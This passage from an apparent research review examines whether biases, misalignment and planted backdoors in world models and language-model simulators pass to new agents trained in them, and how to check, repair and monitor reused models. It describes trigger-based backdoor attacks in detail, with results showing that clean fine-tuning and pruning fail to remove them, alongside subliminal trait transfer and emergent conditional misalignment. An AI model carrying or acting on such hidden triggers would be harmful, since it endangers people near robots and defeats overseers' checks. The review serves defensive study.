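Experiments also show that the starting model matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that the student learns almost the same shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Different models represent concepts in different directions. A shift extracted from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

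*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the same dependence by treating the teacher as a nearly random network that turns a bias into patterns of numbers. Only a student with the same random structure can trace the patterns back to the bias. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. According to the paper, paraphrasing also destroys it, but Liu and colleagues cite work in which the signal survived rewriting.

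Traits may also pass between different model families. Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's plans, and its destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. But the evidence is weak, because one of the three runs ended at 3.6%, well below the original model.

### Does this apply to an agent in a simulated world?

In all these experiments, the student learned to imitate the teacher's text. An agent that learns by reinforcement in a simulated world normally reads the simulator's text without being trained to imitate it. The updates change only the probabilities of the agent's own actions, so the theorem doesn't apply.

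Some training methods make the agent imitate the simulator. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* also describes a method in which a language model writes complete interactions, including the agent's side, for another model to copy. The Qwen Team cites Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to predict terminal output as well as to act, which roughly doubled the agents' scores on one benchmark. If a language model wrote that output, and the agent started from the same weights as that model, the setup would be very close to subliminal learning.

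#### Traits that travel through rewards

A simulator that judges success can also influence the agent through a narrower channel, the reward. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual experiment by having a neutral student write the number lists. A judge that "loved" an animal only indicated which of two lists it preferred. Training on those labels made the student more likely to choose the judge's animal, and training on swapped labels made it less likely. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect was clear for cats and lions and weak for pandas.

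In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a setup closer to DreamGym's, training the student with GRPO and using a biased judge's score as the reward. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of text and pair of animals. Two failed a validity check, and in 17 the student's preference moved towards the judge's favourite animal. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites.

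The effects were small. Kim and Choi give the example of a 7% difference in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and in several of the 17 cases the student's actual answers hardly changed. They detected no transfer from judges of the other model family. But when they gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of that preference appeared in the students' answers.

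When DreamGym's agent and simulator both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they meet the most important condition for this kind of transfer. But DreamGym's rewards carry much less information than those of Kim and Choi's judges, which gave finely graded scores to meaningless text. DreamGym's simulator gives a single 0 or 1 for a whole attempt at a real task. The experiments suggest that transfer could happen through DreamGym's rewards, but they don't show that it does or how large it would be. For office tasks, the Qwen Team used a 397-billion-parameter simulator to train a 35-billion-parameter agent. The two models came from the same family but couldn't have started from the same weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect hidden transfer there.

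Choosing a simulator from another family should therefore reduce hidden carry-over but not visible carry-over, because an agent from any family would learn to open more pages if the search results left out the answer.

No published test appears to have checked whether a language-model simulator's own traits or misalignment pass to an agent trained in its world. Researchers could take two identical simulators, fine-tune one to prefer deleting things when it acts as an agent, have both simulate the same terminal, and train identical agents in each. If the agents then behaved differently on a real computer, researchers could repeat the training with program code, rather than the simulator, calculating the reward. The difference would disappear if it had come through the reward and remain if it had come through the simulated terminal's output.

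### Robots that predict and act with one network

The Qwen Team compares its combined agent and world model to the "World Action Models" that robotics researchers have begun to build. These networks take camera images and an instruction, and predict both the upcoming video and the robot's movements. Cosmos Policy, which has a similar design, rated many failed robot actions as successes.

Most of such a network is used both to predict video and to choose actions. If the actions come from separate output layers, an engineer can delete those layers, but the shared layers will still have learned whatever helped to produce the first robot's actions. If the network generates video and actions together as one sequence, there may be no separate action layers to delete. In that case, the engineer can only supply the new robot's action and have the network generate the video that follows.

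With o for the current picture, g for the instruction, a for the action and o′ for the next picture, the network learns

P(o′, a | o, g) = P(a | o, g) × P(o′ | o, a, g)

The first factor on the right is the old robot's policy. The new robot needs only the second, which is the left side divided by the policy. This division is unreliable for actions the old robot rarely took. Suppose the old robot swept its arm to the left in 0.1% of recordings, made up of 0.08% in which a cup then fell over and 0.02% in which it stayed upright. The true chance of a fall after a sweep is therefore 80%. If the network estimates both figures as 0.05%, each is off by only 0.03 percentage points, but the estimated chance of a fall drops to 50%. The same error would hardly matter for an action the old robot took 99% of the time.

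The second factor still includes the instruction g, which shouldn't affect the prediction, since a cup falls the same way whatever the robot was told to do. But recordings of successful demonstrations end with the instruction carried out, so a network given "put the cup on the shelf" may predict a cup on the shelf even if the new robot's movement would miss it. Changing the instruction while keeping the picture and the action fixed would show whether the prediction depends on the instruction.

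Nobody seems to have published a test in which researchers removed the action part from one of these networks and gave the rest to a robot with a different goal. The tests of Cosmos Policy are not encouraging, since its success score hardly depended on the action.

### Other people on the road

Some world models contain agents even though they weren't built from one. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort world models by the laws their predictions must follow. They list driving under physical laws and people's beliefs, goals and norms under social laws, but note that real systems mix the two. A driving model has to predict both how a car skids and whether the driver behind will brake.

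If b is what the other driver does, the transition kernel for the car is

P(s′|s,a) = Σ_b P(s′|s,a,b) × P(b|s,a)

The last factor, the other driver's policy, can depend on things about the first agent that the model never records. Suppose the first agent was a test car with visible sensors and a company logo, and 90% of drivers let it merge. If 5% of refusals lead to a collision, merging has a 0.5% risk. An ordinary-looking car that only 60% of drivers let in would have a 2% risk, but a model trained on the test car's logs would still predict 0.5%.

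The other drivers' courtesy is a confounder here, as the ice was earlier. An engineer could give the simulated drivers a separate policy that others can inspect and replace, then train the new agent with both polite and impatient drivers. This would leave the physical part of the model unchanged. Deleting the simulated drivers wouldn't fix the problem, because the new agent has to practise with traffic.

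## Has planted behaviour in a world model survived into a new agent?

In simulation, behaviour planted in a world model has carried over into a new agent. Planted behaviour is easier to study than unplanned traits because researchers know what they put into the model and what to look for afterwards. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that traced an unplanned trait from a world model into a new agent.

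The closest test is in *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers planted backdoors in DreamerV3 world models, using a small red patch in the camera picture as the trigger. The attacker wanted the patch to make the agent move every joint of its simulated body to a chosen setting, called the target action. The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting user who had downloaded one of these models. This user trained the reward head from scratch for the task at hand, and trained a new actor and critic on imagined rollouts. All the user's data were clean, meaning that they never contained the patch.

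The table gives the average total reward per episode, out of a possible 1,000. The last column gives the number of joints that ended up within 0.2 of the target when the patch was in view.

| Task | Clean model, no patch | Planted model, no patch | Planted model, patch | Joints at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 958 | 961 | 42 | 6 of 6 |
| Cheetah run | 874 | 861 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadruped walk | 697 | 519 | 209 | 8 of 12 |
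| Walker run | 491 | 445 | 40 | 4 of 6 |

A patch on the picture might confuse any agent, so Riaño and colleagues also tried it on agents trained with clean models. The patch had little effect on their scores, which stayed at 940 on Walker walk and went from 887 to 875 on Cheetah run. The largest drop was from 579 to 540, on Walker run. The collapse in scores shown in the table must therefore come from the models with planted behaviour.

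On Walker walk and Cheetah run, the planted models were about as useful as clean ones when the patch was out of view. The planted Quadruped model lowered the new agent's score by about a quarter, but a user would need to compare it with a clean model to notice. Ordinary checks of picture and prediction quality singled out one of four planted models. The other three fell within the range of seven clean ones.

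The new user also chooses how long the imagined rollouts are, but changing their length gave no protection. On Walker walk, the patch lowered the score to 42 whether the rollouts had 5, 15 or 25 steps.

### How a new policy learns the behaviour

The new actor learns the behaviour because, in certain latent states, the planted model makes the target action look like the best choice. It doesn't copy anything from an old actor.

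Suppose the charging robot's new policy trains in a planted model, which predicts that the robot will get stuck for good at one spot in the warehouse aisle unless it reverses. If the robot can reach the charger on the sixth step by reversing first, reversing is worth 0.9^5, or 0.59. Every other command is worth 0, so the policy learns to reverse there. A robot with a different goal would learn the same thing, since a stuck robot can't reach any goal. Replacing the reward head doesn't help, because the head only scores the states that the model predicts.

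So far the policy has only learned a sensible response to a false prediction, and the trigger brings out that response in the wrong place. The new agent still uses the old, planted encoder, which turns any picture with a red patch into the latent state for that spot in the aisle. The robot then reverses wherever the patch is in view, although the patch never appeared in its policy's training. When Riaño and colleagues left the encoder's part out of the attack on Walker walk, the patch had almost no effect, and the agent scored 942 with it and 952 without it.

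A new encoder would presumably break the link, but it would also leave little to reuse, because the old dynamics work only with the latent states that the old encoder produces.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, give a more general reason why the choice of reward offers little protection. They altered ordinary simulators, written in code, so that an agent temporarily lost control of its body if it didn't take the target action after a trigger. They did not need to see or change the rewards, because losing control is bad in almost every task. They prove that if acting at random is never optimal, every optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action when the trigger is present. The same policy is still optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent.

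In three simulated control tasks, the agents took the target action in 92% to 99% of triggered states, and the behaviour also appeared on real robots. But these agents had seen the trigger during training, so their behaviour is easier to explain than that of the DreamerV3 agents.

### A different task for the same body

Walker run is the most relevant case for reuse because the new agent's task differed from the attacker's. Riaño and colleagues planted the behaviour for a walking task, and the new user trained the same simulated body to run. The new agent's score fell from 445 to 40 when the patch was in view.

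Only four of the six joints followed the target. The other two consistently went almost exactly to the opposite setting across runs. Alignment is usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for an action in the target direction and 0 for an unrelated one. Here it was 0.33, which is what four joints at +1 and two at −1 give: (4 − 2)/6. Every joint was at or near an extreme, although the cosine alone could suggest that the attack had mostly failed.

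The disruption carried over fully, but the direction carried over only partly. Riaño and colleagues suggest that the two reversed joints settled into a position that suits running better. They didn't test this, but it would fit the explanation above, since the new reward still affects which imagined futures look best. The walker stopped running either way, so the difference didn't matter in practice to the new user.

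This result covers only one new task on one body, and running is similar to walking. A new agent that mostly visits other states might never learn the planted response, or might learn a different one.

### A model with no reward or policy to reset

The second half of the study used LeWM, a reward-free model that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested. The user gives its planner a picture of the goal, which can change with every episode.

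Riaño and colleagues designed a separate attack for this planner. When the trigger is in view, the attack distorts the scores of candidate plans so that the planner's search selects the target action.

| Task | Planted model: success without patch | With patch | Clean model: success without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 78% | 11% | 81% | 52% |
| TwoRoom (finding a way between rooms) | 87% | 29% | 87% | 87% |
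| PushT (pushing an object) | 82% | 1% | 96% | 94% |
| Cube (moving a block) | 67% | 25% | 68% | 60% |

On Reacher, the patch alone lowered a clean model's success rate by 29 percentage points, so the direction of the actions is better evidence than the success rates. The cosine between the actions and the target was 0.69 to 0.95 for the planted models and about 0 for the clean ones. In another Reacher test, the patch appeared only in the middle of each episode. The cosine was 0.02 before the patch appeared, 0.88 while it was there and 0.06 afterwards, and the arm then reached its goal every time.

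Changing the planner's settings, such as the number of candidate plans, didn't help the user much, and the Reacher cosine never fell below 0.93. But each attack targets one way of using a world model, and Riaño and colleagues don't claim that one planted checkpoint would work on both an actor and a planner. A user who used the model in a way the attacker hadn't expected might escape the attack.

The behaviour can also reach a new agent through a world model that nobody has tampered with, so an engineer who inspects only the checkpoint could miss the attack. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) left a world model's weights alone and altered 5% of the frames from which its imagined rollouts started. Policies trained in those rollouts learned to respond to a trigger, and when the trigger was absent they did as well as normal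 policies. The task was only to steer around a single wall. The researchers also tried a large video model, but its videos were too unrealistic to train a robot on.

### TrojanWorld keeps the old policy

A second backdoor study from September, *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), reports similar control over agents but doesn't test whether it carries over to a new agent. The researchers took a fully trained agent and froze the actor or planner that makes its decisions. They then changed only the world model until that particular actor or planner chose the target action whenever the trigger was in view, and they tested the result with the same frozen actor or planner.

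The study therefore shows that a corrupted world model can control an agent whose policy is unchanged, but not that the behaviour would survive in a new agent. The attackers fitted the model to the old policy's responses, and a new policy could respond differently to the same latent states.

The trigger was a magenta sphere in the simulated scene, visible for about 16% of each episode, and the target setting was 0.5 for every joint. Huang and colleagues tested the attack on DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and R2-Dreamer, a variant of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images. It worked best on R2-Dreamer, where the actions deviated from the target by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.952 for the unaltered agent. On other tasks and agents, the deviation was as high as 0.42. Without the sphere, the compromised agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. Each figure comes from only ten episodes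 per task.

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour continue after the trigger sphere had gone. In R2-Dreamer it did, with a deviation from the planted behaviour of still only 0.033. In TD-MPC2, on the same tasks, the deviation rose from 0.217 to 0.866, close to the normal agent's 0.880. This is probably because the Dreamer agents carry a running memory from step to step, while TD-MPC2 plans from a short stretch of recent images.

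These results matter most to people who load a complete agent, as Hansen and colleagues did when they fine-tuned TD-MPC2 on new tasks. The experiments with fresh actors are more relevant to someone who keeps only the encoder and dynamics.

### Trying to remove it

Riaño and colleagues tried several repairs that need only clean data. Clean fine-tuning continues the model's training on that data. Fine-pruning first switches off the units least active on clean pictures. Adversarial pruning switches off the units that do the most harm when slightly disturbed. Distillation trains the model to match a briefly fine-tuned copy of itself.

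| Repair | Walker walk, no patch | Walker walk, patch | Reacher, no patch | Reacher, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 961 | 42 | 78% | 11% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 946 | 24 | 81% | 8% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 947 | 42 | 82% | 7% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 920 | 22 | 77% | 5% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 197 | 6 | 32% | 16% |
| Distillation | 953 | 42 | 67% | 5% |

None of these repairs restored normal performance with the patch in view, but some weakened the attacker's control over the agent's actions. On Reacher, clean fine-tuning cut the share of triggered steps that closely matched the target action from 95% to 39%. On Walker walk, the share stayed at 100% after clean fine-tuning. Adversarial pruning of 20% cut it to zero on Walker walk, but the walker still couldn't walk when it saw the patch, so checking only for the target action would have made the repair look successful.

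Much heavier fine-tuning did remove the effect on Walker walk, but it also cut the new agent's normal performance by about a third. With a learning rate 30 times as high, the agent scored 670 with the patch and 648 without it. Even those scores may have been lucky, because the same fine-tuning left a clean model with a score of only 156. With less clean data, the planted and clean models both scored around 50.

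Huang and colleagues had similar trouble on Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. Before pruning, the sphere lowered the agent's score by 50%. After fine-pruning of 15% of the units, it lowered the score by 28%, mainly because the behaviour did not last as long. The agent still followed the target closely while the sphere was visible, and its normal score dropped from 654 to 614. A method that retrains the agent to rely less on suspicious features cut the normal score to 438 without weakening the attack.

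Recognising the trigger during operation isn't enough either, because, as Riaño and colleagues point out, a robot has to act at every step, even if a detector has just flagged the image.

#### Why clean data leaves it in place

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains the basic problem with a simple classifier. The classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. For an example with features x and correct answer y, a training step of size η changes the weights w by

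−η (σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ turns the total into a probability. The change is a multiple of x, so a feature that is 0 in every training example keeps its old weight forever.

Suppose a classifier has a weight of 1 for "parcel visible" and a planted weight of 5 for "red patch visible". Clean pictures contain no red patches, so the second weight stays at 5 even after a million training steps. Training on a few pictures that contain a patch and are labelled with the correct answer would start to lower it.

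Real networks share their weights between many features, so enough training on clean pictures will eventually disturb the planted part too. It will also disturb everything else, which is roughly what happened with the heavy fine-tuning. The same argument applies to a false association that the first agent picked up by accident, which would be just as likely to survive training on clean data that never involves it.

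### From planted to unplanned carry-over

For an unplanned behaviour to carry over, it has to arise in the world model by itself and then survive the new agent's training:

P(carry-over) = P(it arises) × P(it survives, given that it arose)

The experiments with planted behaviour don't measure the first factor, because the attackers put the behaviour in the model themselves. They show that the second factor can be high, but they don't measure it for accidental behaviour, because the attackers also designed theirs to last. They also show that a new reward head, actor and critic don't always remove what the old model contained.

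Accidental carry-over probably wouldn't be so precise. When Riaño and colleagues removed parts of the Walker attack one at a time, they found that three of the four were essential for steering the agent to the target action. Ordinary training is unlikely to supply all three together. But in two of those three cases, the patch still cut the walker's score to about 50 or less. Since disrupting an agent takes fewer coincidences than controlling it, unplanned carry-over, if it exists, is more likely to make the new agent fail in certain circumstances than to make it pursue the old agent's goal.

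There is evidence that trigger-like weaknesses can arise by accident in other kinds of network. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that image and language models nobody had poisoned contained counterparts of most planted backdoors. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar findings for models of program code, but says research there is still limited. However, finding a weakness by searching for it doesn't show that it would pass to a new agent.

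Salman and colleagues come closest to testing whether findings about planted behaviour also hold for unplanned behaviour, although they used image classifiers. They first added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard training collection. Classifiers trained on these pictures still reacted to the square after being adapted to new tasks. Next they exaggerated an existing bias in real features, for example by choosing photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. The adapted classifier still tended to classify men as old, even after its last layer was trained on a balanced set.

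The final experiment used an unmodified ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet model associates yellow circles with tennis balls. After the model was adapted to an image collection with no tennis balls, a yellow circle still skewed its answers, but it had little effect on a model trained only on the new collection. So in image classifiers, both planted and unplanned biases survived adaptation.

With yellow squares scattered at random over the new training pictures, retraining every layer removed the planted bias, but retraining only the last layer removed just part of it. Freezing a world model and training new heads on top of it is much like retraining only the last layer.

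Robots can also keep accidental associations. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), a robot trained on standard demonstrations relied on misleading cues when it packed groceries, and further training on the task didn't fix this. When told to pack the hand soap, it knocked over or dropped the soap in 12 of 20 trials, and in 6 of those it packed the chewing gum instead. A robot with more varied early training packed the wrong item in 3 of 20 trials before the further training and in none after it. But this policy kept its own weights, so the experiment didn't test a new policy with an old world model.

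For simulators built from language models, the most relevant result is in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The trained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code. The researchers chose the bad data on purpose, but the format became a trigger simply because it resembled that data. In a related experiment, they trained models on the insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless examples. These models passed the ordinary tests but still misbehaved when the prompt looked like code.

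Preferences that resemble values can also persist in a new model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models, which score a language model's answers, from two families of base model. With identical training data, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and friendship. The difference came from the base models and was "surprisingly durable". A new reward head on an old network could inherit biases in the same way, although a preference between words is very different from a goal that a robot pursues.

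These systems make unplanned carry-over plausible but don't show that it happens, because none of them was a world model that passed a trait to a new agent. They also give some reason to think that it could be easy to fix. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that image models inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the new training data can correct them, often with almost no loss of performance. However, they knew which bias they were correcting. An engineer who knows that the parcel robot's model ignores bystanders can add recordings of bystanders. If she doesn't know, training on ordinary clean data may leave the problem unchanged.

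## How can a world model be checked and repaired before reuse?

It makes sense for a user to start with the quickest and safest checks. Reading the records takes little time, while trials with a real robot take longer and can do damage. The early results also help the user decide what to test later.

| Check | Carry-over it can find | Carry-over it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the records of origin | Old goals in the training objective, gaps in the data, likely confounders | Anything the records leave out, including planted behaviour |
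| Replacing the parts that hold the old goal | An old value function, policy or episode-end predictor that still affects plans | Lost information, and behaviour planted in the encoder and dynamics |
| Trying actions the first agent avoided | Wrong predictions for rare actions, and confounding if someone records real outcomes | Triggers that never appear in the tests |
| Comparing plans with an independent model | Errors that change a decision | Errors that both models share |
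| Running monitored trials | Failures under real working conditions | Failures in situations that the trials didn't include |

### Records of origin

The training objective shows what the network was not trained to represent. If its only losses were for reward, value and policy, as in MuZero, the user should assume that the model ignores bystanders until a test shows otherwise. Counting how often the first agent visited each state and took each action in the training data reveals gaps in coverage.

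The user also needs to know how the first agent chose its actions and what it could sense, because counting can't reveal a confounder such as the ice that the cautious driver noticed but the model didn't include.

Wang and colleagues recommend recording each training item's source, collection conditions, later changes, labelling method and dataset version. This record helps engineers trace a fault and remove the data behind it. But authentic data can still be incomplete, and cleaning can make this worse. For example, a filter that deletes statistical outliers may remove emergency stops, the examples that matter most for safety.

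Records give little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can write false ones. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that good performance on clean tasks can't rule out a trigger either.

### Replacing parts and looking inside

Next, the user replaces the reward head, value function, proposal policy and episode-end predictor. These are the most obvious places where an old goal could remain, but replacing them can't restore information that the encoder dropped. The behaviour planted in DreamerV3 survived this replacement, as well as pruning and light fine-tuning.

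An engineer can check for missing information with a probe, a small network trained to predict a particular fact from the latent state. For example, the engineer could take pictures of the corridor, half of them with a person in it, and train a probe to detect whether the person is there. If the probe does no better than chance on new pictures, the encoder has probably discarded that information, or stored it in a form the probe can't read.

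Wang and colleagues list what such probes should look for. A robot that handles objects needs to represent whether its grasp is secure and what is supporting what. A vehicle needs to represent free space, speeds and who has right of way. Both should track objects that pass out of view. The survey also mentions a test that doesn't require labeled people or objects and compares two value estimates that depend on the past in different ways. If the estimates disagree, the state is missing relevant information from the past.

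A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the information, but not that the dynamics model or the planner uses it. To test whether they do, engineers have to change the latent state to what it would be if a person had appeared, then check whether the predicted future and the chosen plan change.

Published results are still modest and far from the readable world model that Ruthenis hoped for. Wang and colleagues discuss two systems, PIGDreamer and RePo, that are designed to keep relevant information in the latent state. Their main results are rewards and safety costs, which don't show that any latent variable corresponds to a physical hazard. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, notes that latent states are hard to audit because they have no direct physical meaning. Parmar's small experiments included a test on a real DreamerV3 checkpoint,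 but it confirmed only that an attack shifted the actions and did not show what the latent states represented.

### Actions the first agent avoided

A model's predictions can match recordings even if it ignores the actions. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend trying different actions from the same starting situation and comparing the differences the model predicts with those that occur.

Yang and colleagues offer a useful set of actions for testing world models of robots that handle objects. They altered successful movements in six ways: too weak a grip, early release, slipping while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and overshooting the object. They found that the realism of a model's video was a poor guide to whether it followed commands, and that larger models weren't reliably better at following them.

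*DreamTrue* shows that testing a world model on recorded actions can miss many of its errors. Before the model was repaired, it followed recorded arm movements more closely than four rival systems did. But when researchers altered the movements in 160 test cases, human annotators found impossible interactions in 48.12% of the model's videos, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it.

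To repair the model, the researchers collected human labels of visible defects in generated videos and trained a vision-language model to predict them. They then trained the world model further, using those predictions as the reward. The share of videos with impossible interactions fell to 6.25%, and the model's accuracy on recorded actions didn't drop. The method needed no new recordings of robots failing, so it is attractive to someone who has only a checkpoint and some old data.

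Like RENEW, it corrects only predictions that look impossible, so someone still has to carry out the action to find out whether a realistic prediction is right.

Tests can also reveal confounding. Suppose engineers drive a remote-controlled car at speed on a test track on 50 randomly chosen days, about a fifth of them icy. The confounded model puts the risk of a crash at 1% per trip, so it predicts about 0.5 crashes. The true risk of 10.8% would give about 5.4. Three or more crashes would happen about 92% of the time at the true risk, but only 1.4% of the time if the model were right, so 50 trips would probably expose the error.

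### Comparing plans with an independent model

Not every prediction error matters to a planner. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes something such as which plan is safest or whether a plan is allowed. To look for such errors, they recommend scoring a fixed set of plans twice, once in the learned model and once in an independent reference. The cost of the model's errors is then the regret:

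regret = U(best plan) − U(plan the model chose)

Both values of U come from the reference. Suppose three routes to the charger are worth 8, 6 and −10, the last because it passes too close to people. If a model undervalues every route by 5, the best route still ranks first, so the regret is 0. If the model instead has the correct values for the first two routes but values the third at 9, the third ranks first, and choosing it gives a regret of 18.

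The reused model can be compared with an independently trained world model, although errors in the second model also affect the result. Testing both with several new rewards helps to identify why they disagree. For example, an engineer could plan routes with both models to the charger, the loading dock and the cleaning cupboard. If the reused model's routes to all three bend towards the packing station and the other model's routes don't, the reused model probably still encodes part of the old goal. If the models disagree only when the reward penalises driving near people, the cause is more likely to be missing information.

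The comparison depends on the two models being independent. Two models trained on the cautious driver's logs would both predict that speeding is safe, because they share the same confounder. The second model should be trained on data from a different policy, preferably gathered with different sensors. The set of plans must also include a safe one, since even a perfect ranking doesn't help if every plan is dangerous.

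Wang and colleagues present this protocol as a recommendation and found no established version of it in the studies they examined.

### Do simulated scores match real ones?

Real trials are slow, so engineers would like to test the new agent in a learned simulator first. Researchers usually judge the simulator by the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Some also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator misranks policies. If two policies succeed in 70% and 50% of real trials and the simulator reverses their order, the MMRV is 0.2.

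*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a simulator built by fine-tuning Google's video model Veo 2 on robot data. Each test started with real images from the robot's four cameras. The policy chose the robot's movements, Veo generated the images that followed, and the policy used those to choose its next movements. People then judged whether each eight-second video showed success.

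The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. On five familiar tasks, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

The team also edited the starting pictures to change the scene. For the team's best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance least, a new background would hurt it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would hurt it most. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. These results are encouraging, but the correlation is not strong evidence because it covers so few kinds of change. The videos still had faults, especially when the robot handled small objects, and in one case an object appeared from nowhere.

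The simulator also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These are good examples of a world model's predictions matching reality, but they don't show how many dangers the simulator missed.

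*ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) report even higher correlations with real robots. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional physics simulator and found much less agreement.

| Study | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | One policy under several scene changes, real robot | 0.86 |
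| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks, real robot | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies in 90 sessions each, real robot | 0.983 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five policies on each of 20 tasks, best of seven world models, physics simulator | 0.597 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same policies, with the physics simulator run a second time | 0.942 |

The figures aren't directly comparable. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy never reacted to errors in the model's pictures. Zhang and colleagues let the policies react to the model's pictures and calculated the correlation separately for each task. Their low correlation can't be due to chance, because running the physics simulator twice gave 0.942.

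*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, points out that the agreement between simulated and real results depends on which policies researchers test. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. A new agent that trained in the reused model may well do both, so a high correlation for other policies is weak evidence that the simulator will rank the new agent correctly.

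#### Right score, wrong failure

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether policies failed in the same way in the world model as in the physics simulator. In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of episodes and failed while placing a block in 16%. In the DreamDojo world model, these figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would try to improve placing when the main problem was grasping.

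The models also missed sudden changes in difficulty. The researchers found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change had a large effect on success. When they turned a bottle from −60° to −80°, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across all the pairs and models, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change. A policy that looks robust in a learned simulator may therefore fail after a small change in the scene.

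Automated judges can also introduce errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its vision-language judge was more lenient than people, and that a GPT-4 model gave high scores to some videos in which almost nothing had moved. Its world model failed mainly when the robot touched objects. Adding failed interactions to the training data helps with this. When *ProWorld* did so, its model predicted fewer false successes.

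### Trials with the real robot

Suppose the charging robot completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering this bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must be independent and resemble the situations in which the robot will work. A thousand runs down one quiet aisle on one afternoon don't meet these conditions. The average can also hide a high failure rate for one hazard. If a bystander appeared in only 20 of the 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate near bystanders is about 14%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of events and opportunities separately for each hazard.

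The bound gives no protection against a trigger that never appeared in the trials. Suppose a red patch always makes the robot fail, but only one situation in 10,000 contains such a patch. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 trials includes it. The bound would still be correct for the warehouse as it was during the trials, since the overall failure rate there is only 0.01%. But if a supplier starts putting red labels on a twentieth of its boxes, the failure rate could jump to around 5%, and an attacker could raise it to 100% by holding up a red patch each time.

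#### Monitoring

Because trials can't include everything, the robot needs monitoring after they end. The simplest monitor compares each prediction with what happened next:

e = ‖predicted next state − observed next state‖

A large prediction error can mean that the model is wrong, a sensor has failed, the floor has changed or someone is attacking the system. Wang and colleagues stress that the error doesn't identify the cause, and that a small error doesn't prove that the system is safe. If the monitor uses the model's own latent states, a planted encoder could distort both the predicted and the observed states it compares. Wheel sensors or a separate camera would give a more independent check.

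An alarm is useful only if it comes while the robot can still act on it, for example before its last chance to brake for an obstacle. Engineers should measure how long the alarm takes to go off after the danger begins, and how long the robot then takes to respond effectively, such as by slowing down or switching to a simple backup controller.

The new system can first run in the background, making predictions while another controller is in control. If the predictions look good, engineers can give the system control of a small area and keep an earlier version ready to restore. Liu and colleagues recommend logging each imagined future together with the safety decision and the real outcome. Engineers can then count the most important cases, where the model predicted safety but the robot did something unsafe.

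After a repair, some earlier checks have to be redone. A new encoder changes what every latent state means, so old probes and uncertainty thresholds may no longer work. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the old and new versions on the same fixed set of cases and setting the pass mark before seeing the results.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe to use?

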